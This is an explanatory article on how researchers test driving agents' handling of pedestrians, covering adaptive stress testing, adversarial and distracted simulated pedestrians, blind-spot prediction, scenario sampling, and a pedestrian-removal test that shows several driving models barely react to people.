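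Despite the collisions, the agent's estimates may have been accurate for the world it trained in, where a person near the road was no threat to its return.

Also, the search looked for scenes where the critic estimated a low expected return, but the actor's driving caused the collisions. Although the actor and critic usually share most of their network and tend to agree, a critic could assign a very low return to a scene with a person in the road while the actor held its speed.

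### Separating three explanations

The collisions also don't show why the agent hit people. It may not have detected them, it may have detected them but expected them to keep out of its way, as everyone had in training, or it may have put little weight on avoiding them. Depending on the cause, a developer might have to change the network's input, the pedestrians it trains among, or the reward.

A low-return search can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses only one number, which already combines likelihood and harm. In the invented crossing from the first section, holding speed is worth $10(1-p) - 100p$ points, where $p$ is the chance of a collision. An agent would value holding speed at 8.9 points whether it put the chance at 1% and the loss at 100 points, or the chance at 10% and the loss at 1 point.

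Rupprecht and colleagues did not try to distinguish between the explanations. The controls proposed here are not in their paper, and no one has run them on their agent.

A tester could begin without the decoder, using the simulator directly to create a counterfactual pair of the same scene with and without a pedestrian 12 metres ahead of the car. If the agent's outputs differ, it has detected her. If they don't, the network may still detect people but have learned that they make no difference. The tester then has to examine the network's internal activity, for example by training a small classifier to tell from it whether the scene contains a person.

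*Understanding RL Vision* describes this kind of inspection for an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. It presents an interface for exploring which objects the agent's network detects and how they affect the agent's expected return and actions. The interface helped trace one of the agent's failures to an obstacle that was temporarily hidden. It also revealed cases where the network responded to a feature that wasn't there.

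The tester could check whether the agent expects people to keep clear by moving the pedestrian to 2 metres in front of the car. At 8 metres per second, the car reaches her in a quarter of a second. At a normal walking pace she covers about 35 centimetres in that time, too little to get out of the way from the middle of the lane. If the agent had been counting on her to move, its expected return should now fall sharply. If it falls only a little, the agent gives little weight to the collision.

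Such a state is far from anything the agent encountered in training, so its estimate may be unreliable. An agent that has never hit anyone can't have learned from experience how a collision affects its reward. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the reward the same and training a new copy of the agent among distracted pedestrians. If the copy learns to yield, the reward was adequate and the first agent lacked experience. If it keeps taking large risks with people, the reward is the likely cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts, using the numbers from the invented crossing.

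| Check | Agent does not detect people | Agent expects people to keep clear | Agent puts little weight on hitting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity reveals a person in the scene | no | yes | yes |
| Value of holding speed, person 12 m ahead | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Value of holding speed, person 2 m ahead | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| New copy trained among distracted people, same reward | probably learns to yield | learns to yield | brakes only if a collision is more than 27% likely |

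The bottom-left entry assumes that the agent has access to the information. It did in the 2019 experiment, because the segmentation frames labeled people separately. The 27% at the bottom right comes from the same calculation as the 2.7% in the first section, but with a penalty of 1 point instead of 100. If the retrained copy learned to yield, the tester could also run the low-return search on it and count how often endangered pedestrians appear, to find out how much evidence their absence from the first agent's samples provided.

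A tester could also make the pedestrians less extreme. Those in the two environments either always took care or never did, but someone looking at a phone glances up now and then. *Watch Out! Modelling Pedestrians with Egocentric Distractions* (Kremer, Haworth and colleagues, 2020) offers a model of simulated pedestrians that computes the probability that a distracted person looks up, based on the person's characteristics and surroundings. A tester could lower this probability in steps and measure how the collision rate changes. The rate should stay low throughout if the agent avoids people by its own efforts, and climb if it depends on them to avoid the car.

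*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) argues against using scripted pedestrians at all, because they lack the variety and uncertainty of real people crossing a road. It hypothesizes that training the pedestrians and the car together produces more realistic encounters than training the car against pedestrians with fixed behaviour. One drawback is that pedestrians trained with a particular car may adapt to its habits, while real pedestrians would usually be encountering the car for the first time.

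### Blind spots from the training environment

According to the same paper, jaywalking depends on personality traits that the car can't observe. The 2019 agent had a similar problem, because a segmentation frame marks certain pixels as "person" but doesn't show whether that person is looking at a phone. Until one of them moves, a careful pedestrian who will wait at the kerb and a distracted one who is about to step out can be the same state to the agent.

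Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose example was a simulator without ambulances, give a formal definition of such cases. Let $A(s, a)$ be 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in the real situation $s$, and 1 if it is not. A state $s_{\text{sim}}$, as the agent represents it, is a *blind spot* if

$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \text{ such that } A\big(s_{\text{real}}, \pi(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1,$$

where $s_{\text{real}}$ is one of the real situations that look like $s_{\text{sim}}$ to the agent and $\pi(s_{\text{sim}})$ is the action it takes. A single real situation in which the action is unacceptable makes the state a blind spot. No number of acceptable outcomes can prove that it isn't one, because the next situation that looks the same may be different. An agent that has driven past a thousand careful people at the kerb has a thousand acceptable outcomes and may still hit the next person.

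The pedestrian at the kerb is an easier case than the ambulance because slowing down is acceptable whether the pedestrian is careful or distracted, and the agent loses only a little time. An agent could learn to slow down if enough of the pedestrians in training were distracted. The states for careful and distracted pedestrians also stop being identical once someone steps into the road. If the agent still has room to stop at that point and doesn't brake, missing information in its input doesn't explain the failure.

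Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose predicting where an agent has blind spots that more training can't remove, so that it can ask a human for help there. They collect an expert's judgements of the agent's actions, estimate how noisy those judgements are, and train a classifier to give the probability that a state is a blind spot. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For instance, an agent with no feature for ambulances might still detect that a vehicle is unusually large or unusually coloured.

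They tested the idea on two simple games rather than on driving, with a program as the expert. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent learned in a version with only good fruit. In the test version, some of the fruit on the right side was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. Its state did not include the type of fruit, so the agent moved towards good and bad fruit alike.

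The classifier's performance depended heavily on where the judgements came from. The team measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier finds every blind spot without a false alarm. When the expert objected only to serious mistakes, judgements of randomly chosen states gave a score of 0.70 on states the classifier had not seen before. Correcting the agent while it played gave 0.52. Letting the agent watch the expert play, then asking the expert about the moves on which they differed, gave 0.15. An expert player avoids bad fruit, so its games contain hardly any states near it. Recordings of careful traffic likewise contain few of the moments in which a driver most needs to know what to do.

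In the other game, a version of FlappyBird, missing those moments made the agent do worse than if it had never asked for help. It scored −316 without help and 13 with help at every step. With a classifier trained on corrections, it scored −125 and asked for help 14% of the time. With a classifier trained on the expert's own games, it asked only 5% of the time and scored −373. The states in these games consist of three to five numbers, so the scores don't carry over to a street scene, but the advantage of training on corrections probably does. On the road, a correction corresponds to a safety driver taking over from the car. Takeovers provide a record of the situations the car itself gets into, including those a careful human driver would have avoided.

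## How can a search find the situations in which the agent fails?

Rupprecht and colleagues scripted their distracted pedestrians by hand because they already suspected that the agent would hit people who ignored cars. A tester without such a suspicion can use an algorithm to control the pedestrian, which tries many movements and learns which ones lead to a collision. Unlike a search for single states, this produces whole scenarios. The agent drives through them in a closed loop, so every crash in the results happened in the simulator.

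One such method, *adaptive stress testing*, comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for the most likely way for aircraft to come dangerously close to each other despite its instructions. They looked for the most likely failure because a search can make almost any system fail, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. It is more useful to know how little has to go wrong before the system fails.

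### A second learner controls the pedestrian

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph (11.17 metres per second) on a two-lane road with no other traffic. A second learner, called the solver, controls everything that would otherwise be random. At each time step, it chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are her acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of her position and velocity. A collision can therefore result from her movement, faulty sensing, or both.

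The team used three starting layouts. In the first, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, roughly at the kerb, and walks into the road at 1.4 metres per second. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle of the lane. In the third, two pedestrians walk towards each other, one starting 2 metres from the middle of the lane and the other starting 5 metres from the middle on the opposite side.

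The car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a set of formulas for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, not a learned agent. Koren and colleagues adapted the model to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow, which makes the car stop at the crosswalk. The car ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. The team knew this was unsafe and wanted to find out whether the search would exploit it.

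### How the reward favours likely crashes

The solver's reward at each step is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian,} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision,} \\ -\ln(1 + M) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the solver's numbers are from the expected ones, relative to how much they normally vary. In the team's model, the expected numbers correspond to pedestrians holding their course and sensors making no errors. The team sets the variance of a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.1 in one direction, so a sudden acceleration of 0.95 m/s² in that direction, with everything else as expected, gives $M = 3$.

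The solver loses $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points, for each step at distance 3. A run lasts at most 100 steps, so if the pedestrian behaves this oddly at every step and the car hits her, the solver loses only 139 points. If the run ends without a collision and the pedestrian is 2 metres from the car, it loses 12,000. Any crash therefore scores better than any miss, and the crash that needs the least unusual behaviour scores best. The $1{,}000\,d$ term helps early in training, before the solver has caused a crash, because the solver's score improves as the pedestrian gets closer to the car.

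The formula measures likelihood only roughly. The team models the pedestrian with a bell curve, so the log-probability falls with the square of $M$, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $M$. One step at distance 15 gets a penalty of $\ln 16$, or 2.77 points, the same as two steps at distance 3, although the model makes the single jolt about $10^{45}$ times less likely. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a penalty proportional to the log-probability, because its sum over a run gives the log-probability of the whole run. For the crosswalk, however, the paper uses $M$ itself, which still penalizes large jolts too little.

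### What the search found at the crosswalk

Koren and colleagues compared two solvers, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising branches more often. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to choose the six numbers from the relative position and speed of the car and pedestrian. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely crash, and a simulator call advances the simulation by one time step.

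| Starting layout | Tree search: calls | Tree search: score | Score without sensor errors | Deep learning: calls | Deep learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely crash than tree search did in all three layouts. Part of this lead comes from the sensor errors, because tree search had trouble setting them to exactly zero, and many tiny errors add up over a run. Tree search still scores worse when the sensor errors are left out.

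The paper claims that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search. This is true of the first and third layouts, but in the second it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are the average for a single run multiplied by 100, because the team considered 100 runs necessary for a reliable result. In the second layout, a single tree-search run found a collision after about 18,500 calls, while deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 to settle on its answer.

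The second layout also produced the most informative crash. A score of −1.7 for the whole run means the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. She walked straight ahead at a steady speed, and the car hit her because it ignored her until she was in the road. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this crash and suggest it should look beyond the kerb. Like Rupprecht and colleagues, they knew about the flaw in advance, so the result doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

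In the other two layouts, a pedestrian turned towards the car. In the tree-search version of the first of these, she almost stopped and then turned sharply into the car. The team blames the pedestrian for these crashes and acknowledges that they don't help a designer improve the car.

Each of these searches covers a single starting layout. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) describe a layout by five values: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance and speed. Trying ten settings of each would take 100,000 searches. They instead train one solver on random starts, with the car between 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk and travelling at 8.3 to 14.0 metres per second. They expect this to take much less computing because similar starts should lead to similar crashes. The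 solver also keeps track of its earlier actions, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, which commercial simulators may not expose.

If the search succeeds, no other single failure is more likely than the one it found. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer value the method partly for this bound. They warn, however, that the search needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on the most likely failure of one kind even if other kinds are more likely. The bound is also a poor guide to the overall failure rate, because many individually unlikely failures can add up.

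### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to this kind of search is that it finds crashes that were not the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran tree search with the original reward on a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted a run as a failure if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car came that close to the first. In all 25 failures, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. They made two changes to the reward and tested each separately.

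The first change counts a crash only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of proper driving. RSS defines a minimum safe distance. For a pedestrian who is crossing, and so has no speed along the road, it is

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ the most it may accelerate during that time, and $b$ the braking required of it afterwards. A situation is dangerous when the two are too close both along and across the road. From then on, the rules prescribe a proper response, such as braking at a rate of at least $b$.

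Corso and colleagues set $a$ to about 1 m/s², $b$ to 6.9 m/s² and the response time $\rho$ to zero, because their simulated car responds without delay. At 8 metres per second, the speed in the first section's invented crossing, the safe distance is then 4.7 metres. A response time of one second raises it to 14.4 metres. A pedestrian 12 metres ahead is far enough away under the first setting but too close under the second, so the tester's choice of response time can determine whether the car was at fault. The team advises industrial users to choose these values carefully.

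One solver learned from the original reward and another from the RSS reward, both in a scene with a single car and pedestrian. Each trained solver then generated 1,000 runs. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one of these crashes, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The solver had produced those errors, so a tester would still have to check whether real sensors make similar ones.

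The second change gives the solver a bonus for finding a failure whose path differs from the paths of failures it has already found. To compare two paths, the method cuts each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between matching segments. The team tried this change on the scene with two cars and two pedestrians.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Variety reward |
|---|---|---|
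| Car too close to a pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car too close to a pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Second car too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the variety reward alone, ten of the 25 failures pointed to possible faults in the cars' driving, where none had before. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. The team left combining this reward with the RSS reward to future work. The variety reward compares paths rather than causes, so the search can earn it for two pedestrians who take different routes into the road, even if both expose the same flaw.

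Under these rules, a car can be free of fault in a crash it could have avoided. As the previous section showed, a car travelling at 8 metres per second can barely stop for someone who steps out 4 metres ahead. If the person steps out from behind a parked van and the car is passing at only 4 metres per second, braking at 2 m/s² is enough. Whether the crash was avoidable therefore depends on how far back the tester looks. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules for keeping a distance from other road users, which require nothing of the car until the distance becomes dangerous, so driving fast past the van doesn't count as a fault. A car can also break the rules by braking too gently in a crash that full braking would not have prevented.

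Giving another driver the same scenario tests more directly whether a crash was avoidable. Lee and colleagues developed a version of their method, called differential stress testing, that runs two systems in parallel and searches for cases in which only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. If a second driving agent gets through the same scenario unharmed, the first agent's crash was avoidable, even if the second agent succeeds only because it drives more slowly.

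### Searching against learned agents

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, criticise the crosswalk study because pedestrians were to blame for most of its collisions and because the car followed simple rules. They tested two learned agents and did not interfere with the sensors. Each agent follows a lead car on a highway and aims to stay two seconds behind it. An adversary, another learned program, drives the lead car. Its reward is one divided by the time gap between the cars, so the reward rises as the gap shrinks. Limits on the lead car's speed and acceleration keep its driving plausible. The agent is the rear car, so a collision normally counts as its fault.

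The adversary drove 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes against each agent. The agent trained by imitation crashed 11,227 times, and the one trained by reinforcement learning crashed 16 times. In earlier ten-hour tests with scripted lead cars, neither had crashed, and the imitation agent had even looked safer because its time gap never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the other agent. The adversarial episodes, unlike the scripted tests, revealed that the imitation agent speeds up whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the lead car is already braking and the agent is closing in on it fast.

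The comparison with scripted tests is less impressive after accounting for driving time. The adversarial tests covered more than 8,000 simulated hours. Even in the speed range where the adversary succeeded soonest, it needed an average of 245 episodes, or about 20 hours of driving, to cause its first crash, so a ten-hour adversarial test might well have found nothing either.

The reinforcement-learning agent's results suggest that many of the imitation agent's crashes were avoidable. In the speed range both agents were trained on, the imitation agent crashed 2,433 times, while an adversary trained against the reinforcement-learning agent caused no collisions in 12,500 episodes. Within its limits, the lead car apparently couldn't force a competent follower to crash.

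Training an adversary takes a lot of simulation. In *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) avoid this by first working out where the agent is likely to be weak. They test an agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive from camera images in CARLA. From recordings of its ordinary drives, they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain its behaviour. They treat the agent as uncertain when the inferred reward falls more than two standard deviations below its average. Their method disturbs the drive only at those moments, either by adding faint noise to the camera image or by slightly changing the actions of other road users. The table gives the rate of collisions with pedestrians at a crossing, averaged over 50 episodes.

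| When the method adds noise | Noise in the camera image | Noise in the pedestrian's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| At random moments | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| At every step | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Only when the agent seems uncertain | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The noise added to the pedestrian's actions is at most 0.001, so she behaves almost normally and is hard to blame for the collisions. Sharif and Marijan report that the agent typically failed to brake. The agent's reward subtracts points for hitting vehicles and objects but has no separate term for hitting people.

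The last two rows are puzzling, because noise at every step includes noise at the uncertain moments, yet it led to far fewer collisions than noise at those moments alone. Constant noise may change the drive so early that the agent never gets into the same situations. It is also surprising that such tiny disturbances raise the collision rate from under 1% to almost 50%. Someone should repeat the experiment before testers rely on this method.

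### Pedestrians trained to cause collisions

Other researchers train the pedestrian directly. In *Suicidal Pedestrian*, Yuhang Yang and colleagues (2023) use reinforcement learning in CARLA to train a pedestrian to seek out the car. One reward trains the pedestrian to collide with the car in any way possible, and another to collide with it at high speed. The two can start anywhere on the map, though the master's thesis of the same title adds that the distance between them is limited. Yang and colleagues tested the pedestrian on two agents that had learned by imitation to drive from sensor data, and report that it exposed errors in the agents' decisions. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and Redmill (2023) also take the momentum of the collision into account when training a pedestrian, which leads to more severe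 crashes.

A pedestrian trained to collide with the car tests something different from Rupprecht and colleagues' distracted pedestrians, who ignored the car but did not aim for it. An agent that yields to every distracted person may still hit someone who runs at it from the side. If the pedestrian's reward depends only on the collision, nothing keeps her behaviour realistic. The collisions she causes are therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't understand pedestrians, unless the tester also checks which ones were avoidable.

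One remedy is to restrict how the pedestrian moves. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) takes walking speeds and accelerations from distributions in earlier research and limits how quickly a pedestrian can change speed. Its search chooses five values that define a whole crossing scenario, and the reward combines RSS violations, distance and collisions. In *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) use a similar reward at a pedestrian crossing. They call a scenario risky when the car fails to meet its safety requirement, even if there is no crash.

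Another approach is to start from a better model of how people walk. In *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues (2022) note that earlier generators relied on simple rules of thumb for pedestrian behaviour, and aim for more diversity. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) builds its adversarial scenarios on a model of human crossing behaviour and uses them to tune a car's controller. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) trains both the car and the pedestrian in CARLA with a reward that combines realistic behaviour with safety constraints, including a penalty for collisions.

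Recent work also covers pedestrians whom the car can't see in time. *OnCue* (2026) generates dangerous scenarios with hidden road users and lets the tester control the timing. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, running each 15 times at limited speed. When a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstacle, the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs. When a scooter accelerated towards it during a left turn, it failed to change its path in 9 runs.

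With 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the pedestrian scenario is about 45% to 92%, so the vehicle clearly had trouble with it. The paper calls the result definitive evidence of physical risk. To prove the vehicle was at fault, however, the team would also need to show that an attentive human driver, or a vehicle that slowed before the obstacle, would have reacted in time.

### Sampling typical failures instead of the worst one

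Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, and training a simulated pedestrian to collide at high speed searches for one of the worst. A developer may instead want to see the full range of situations in which an agent behaves in a certain way, with common situations appearing more often than rare ones. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. If the car will only drive in New York City, it is more useful to know that it also swerves, less violently, when a pedestrian steps towards it at low speed.

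RoCUS draws scenarios at random with a probability that depends on both how common they are and how strongly they show the behaviour. Let $t$ be a scene, $\tau$ the path that the agent takes through it, and $b$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the size of a swerve. To find cases in which $b$ equals a chosen value $b^*$, RoCUS samples from

$$p(t, \tau \mid b = b^*) \propto p(b = b^* \mid t, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid t)\; \pi(t),$$

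where $\pi(t)$ is the probability of encountering the scene in deployment. Almost no scene matches the target exactly, so the method accepts near matches and gives them less weight the further they are from it. To draw samples, it changes the current scene slightly, runs the agent again and compares the weights of the two scenes. It always moves to a scene with a higher weight and sometimes to one with a lower weight. Over many steps, this procedure, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo, visits each scene in proportion to its weight.

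A second mode looks for high values of $b$ instead of a particular one. It converts $b$ into a score $\beta$ between 0 and 1, according to how many standard deviations it lies above or below its average, and weights each scene by

$$\pi(t)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where a smaller $\sigma$ makes the method stricter. The following invented figures show the effect for $\sigma = 0.1$.

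| Scene | How common it is | Swerve | Score $\beta$ | Share of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 90% | 0 m | 0.42 | almost 0% |
| Pedestrian steps towards the car | 9.9% | 1 m | 0.95 | 98.9% |
| Farm animal on the road | 0.1% | 2 m | 0.998 | 1.1% |

A search for the largest swerve would return only the farm animal. If any swerve counted as a failure, a search for the most likely failure would return only the pedestrian. Sampling returns both, and it returns the pedestrian about 90 times as often as the farm animal.

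Zhou and colleagues tried RoCUS on a robot arm and on a simulated robot that moves around obstacles on a flat surface, but not on a driving agent. Using the samples, they found a badly chosen setting in one controller, which they then improved. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier method from the same group, samples images for which a classifier has a chosen level of confidence. The classifier was 97.1% confident that one computer-generated image contained a sphere, although it contained none. When the team removed a small red cylinder from the image, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. For some kinds of confident error, the method generated several examples, while the test set of 15,000 images contained none.

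The failures these methods can find depend on the distribution of scenes the tester supplies, which can deliberately differ from the training data. Booth and colleagues added cones, which the classifier had never seen, and removed all cubes. The classifier confidently mistook cones for cubes. Similarly, for a driving agent trained among careful pedestrians, a tester could include distracted ones and sample the scenes in which the agent keeps its speed. This would be slow because every sample requires a simulated drive, and Booth and colleagues needed almost four seconds per sample just to produce and classify one of their images.

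Booth and colleagues warn that a system can still have defects even if the method finds no bad samples. With one image generator, their method rarely found handwritten digits that the classifier considered ambiguous. Either the sampling was failing, or the classifier was seldom unsure about sharp, realistic digits. They deliberately trained a second classifier to be unsure and ran the method again with the same generator. It found ambiguous digits for all ten pairs they tried, so the sampling worked and the first classifier was seldom unsure. A tester could run the same check on a driving agent by first training one that ignores pedestrians. If the method finds no collisions for that agent, finding none for another agent is very weak evidence that the other agent avoids them.

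## Does the agent react to a pedestrian, or is it safe for another reason?

When a driving agent avoids a collision, it may have noticed the pedestrian and yielded, or it may have planned a path too short to reach her. Both agents have the same collision record, but the one that plans short paths becomes dangerous as soon as a developer retrains it to drive at a normal pace.

Yang, Huang and colleagues separate these explanations with the pedestrian-removal test introduced in the first section.

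### How the edits work

The team did not retrain any of the six models. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 turn sensor data into a bird's-eye view of the road and use it to plan. SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models, which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained to output a driving path.

Each model received three versions of every frame. The original is version O. In version R, software has cut out the pedestrian and filled the gap with plausible background. Version N looks like night, because a formula has darkened the image, tinted it blue, weakened its colours and added noise. For each version, the model plans a path $X$ for the next 2.5 seconds. To compare two paths, the team averages the distance between the positions they give the car at the same moment, at 26 moments 0.1 seconds apart:

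$$\bar{D}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{26}\sum_t \lVert X_t - Y_t \rVert.$$

This gives two displacements,

$$F = \bar{D}(X^O, X^R), \qquad I = \bar{D}(X^O, X^N).$$

The faithfulness displacement $F$ is how far the plan moves because of the pedestrian. The interference displacement $I$ is how far it moves because of a lighting change that the team considers irrelevant to driving. A model that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting has an $F$ much larger than its $I$.

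A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 89.9% of the night versions and 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed. The filled-in background can also leave visible traces. When the team pasted similar patches onto empty road, the effect was 5 to 17% as large as that of removing a pedestrian. Such traces make a model look more responsive to people than it is, so they can't explain a lack of response.

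### Fifteen avoidances in 787 cases

The team ran the test on 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, all with a pedestrian near the car's path. They counted a response as genuine avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre, increased the average clearance from the pedestrian by at least half a metre, and moved further than it did under the night edit. Of the 1,476 combinations of model and scene, 35 met all three criteria.

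That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, and a plan that doesn't change is usually correct for a stationary car. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after telling the models that the car was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second. They looked only at cases that called for a reaction, in which the plan a model made without seeing the pedestrian came within 1 metre of her. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. For every model, the median change was at most 0.03 metres in clearance and 0.08 metres in planned distance.

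Changing the speed input can create a conflict for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. Both models receive several consecutive images, which may show that the car is stationary while the speed input indicates that it is moving. At the recorded speeds, where the inputs don't conflict, one of 53 cases showed genuine avoidance. This is the same rate as at the changed speeds, but one case is too few to confirm it.

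When plans did move, they reduced the clearance to the pedestrian about as often as they increased it (42 and 43 of 121 cases). SimLingo accounts for at least 32 of the 42 reductions. The other five models' plans seldom moved closer to the pedestrian, and mostly didn't move at all.

### The five readings

The team also calculated five readings for each model from 236 nuScenes frames, 88 from Boston and 148 from Singapore.

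*Exposure* is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the path the human driver took. The reported value is the median over all frames in which the human moved at least half a metre.

*Hazard sensitivity* measures how much safety the model gains from seeing the pedestrian, in frames where the plan made without her comes within 1 metre. Clearance here means the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus 1.4 metres for their bodies. For each path, $A$ is 1 if there is no contact and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range from 0 to 1. $T$ is the time at which clearance first drops below 1 metre, as a fraction of the 2.5 seconds, or 1 if it never does. $S$ is the average clearance, with anything above 10 metres counted as 10. Writing $\Delta$ for the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with her removed,

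$$HS = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta S}{1\text{ m}}\right)\right].$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 if seeing her makes no difference.

*Scaling* is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the required braking from the first section, $v^2/2(d-2)$. With the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, a car at 4 metres per second must brake at 1 m/s² and a car at 8 metres per second must brake at 4 m/s². The correlation is positive if the model gains more safety in scenes that require more braking.

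*Specificity* is measured on frames where the pedestrian requires no reaction. It is $\exp(-\bar{D}(X^O, X^R)/0.5\text{ m})$, which equals 1 if removing the pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged and 0.37 if the plan moves by half a metre. A model that never responds to anyone also scores 1, so specificity is only meaningful alongside hazard sensitivity.

*Lighting* is the average $F$ divided by the average $I$.

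The target column gives reference values that the team set themselves. The last two rows give the share of plans that collide with the pedestrian at 8 metres per second, first with her visible and then with her removed from the image.

| Reading | Target | LTF | DiffusionDrive | DiffusionDriveV2 | SimLingo | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
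| Hazard sensitivity | at least 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Scaling | above 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| Specificity | at least 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 | – |
| Lighting | above 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.25 | – |
| Collisions, pedestrian visible | – | 9.9% | 7.6% | 3.1% | 40.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% | – |
| Collisions, pedestrian removed | – | 10.7% | 9.2% | 6.1% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 11.2% | – |

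The models gained between 0.00 and 0.10 from seeing the pedestrian, compared with 0.57 for the recorded human path. The human figure is only a rough reference, because the human's path differs from the models' paths for many reasons besides the pedestrian. The models' small gains are unreliable. For DiffusionDrive, seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a safe pass 9 times and a safe pass into a collision 5 times. For SimLingo, the counts were 21 and 30.

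### A problem with average clearance

Average clearance can be higher for a plan that hits a pedestrian than for one that stops in time, a side effect the paper does not discuss. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second. A plan that ignores her hits her after 1.25 seconds and ends 10 metres beyond her. A plan that brakes at the required 4 m/s² stops 2 metres short of her. Over the 2.5 seconds, the plan that hits her has about 0.9 metres more average clearance, because the formula also counts the distance the car gains after the collision.

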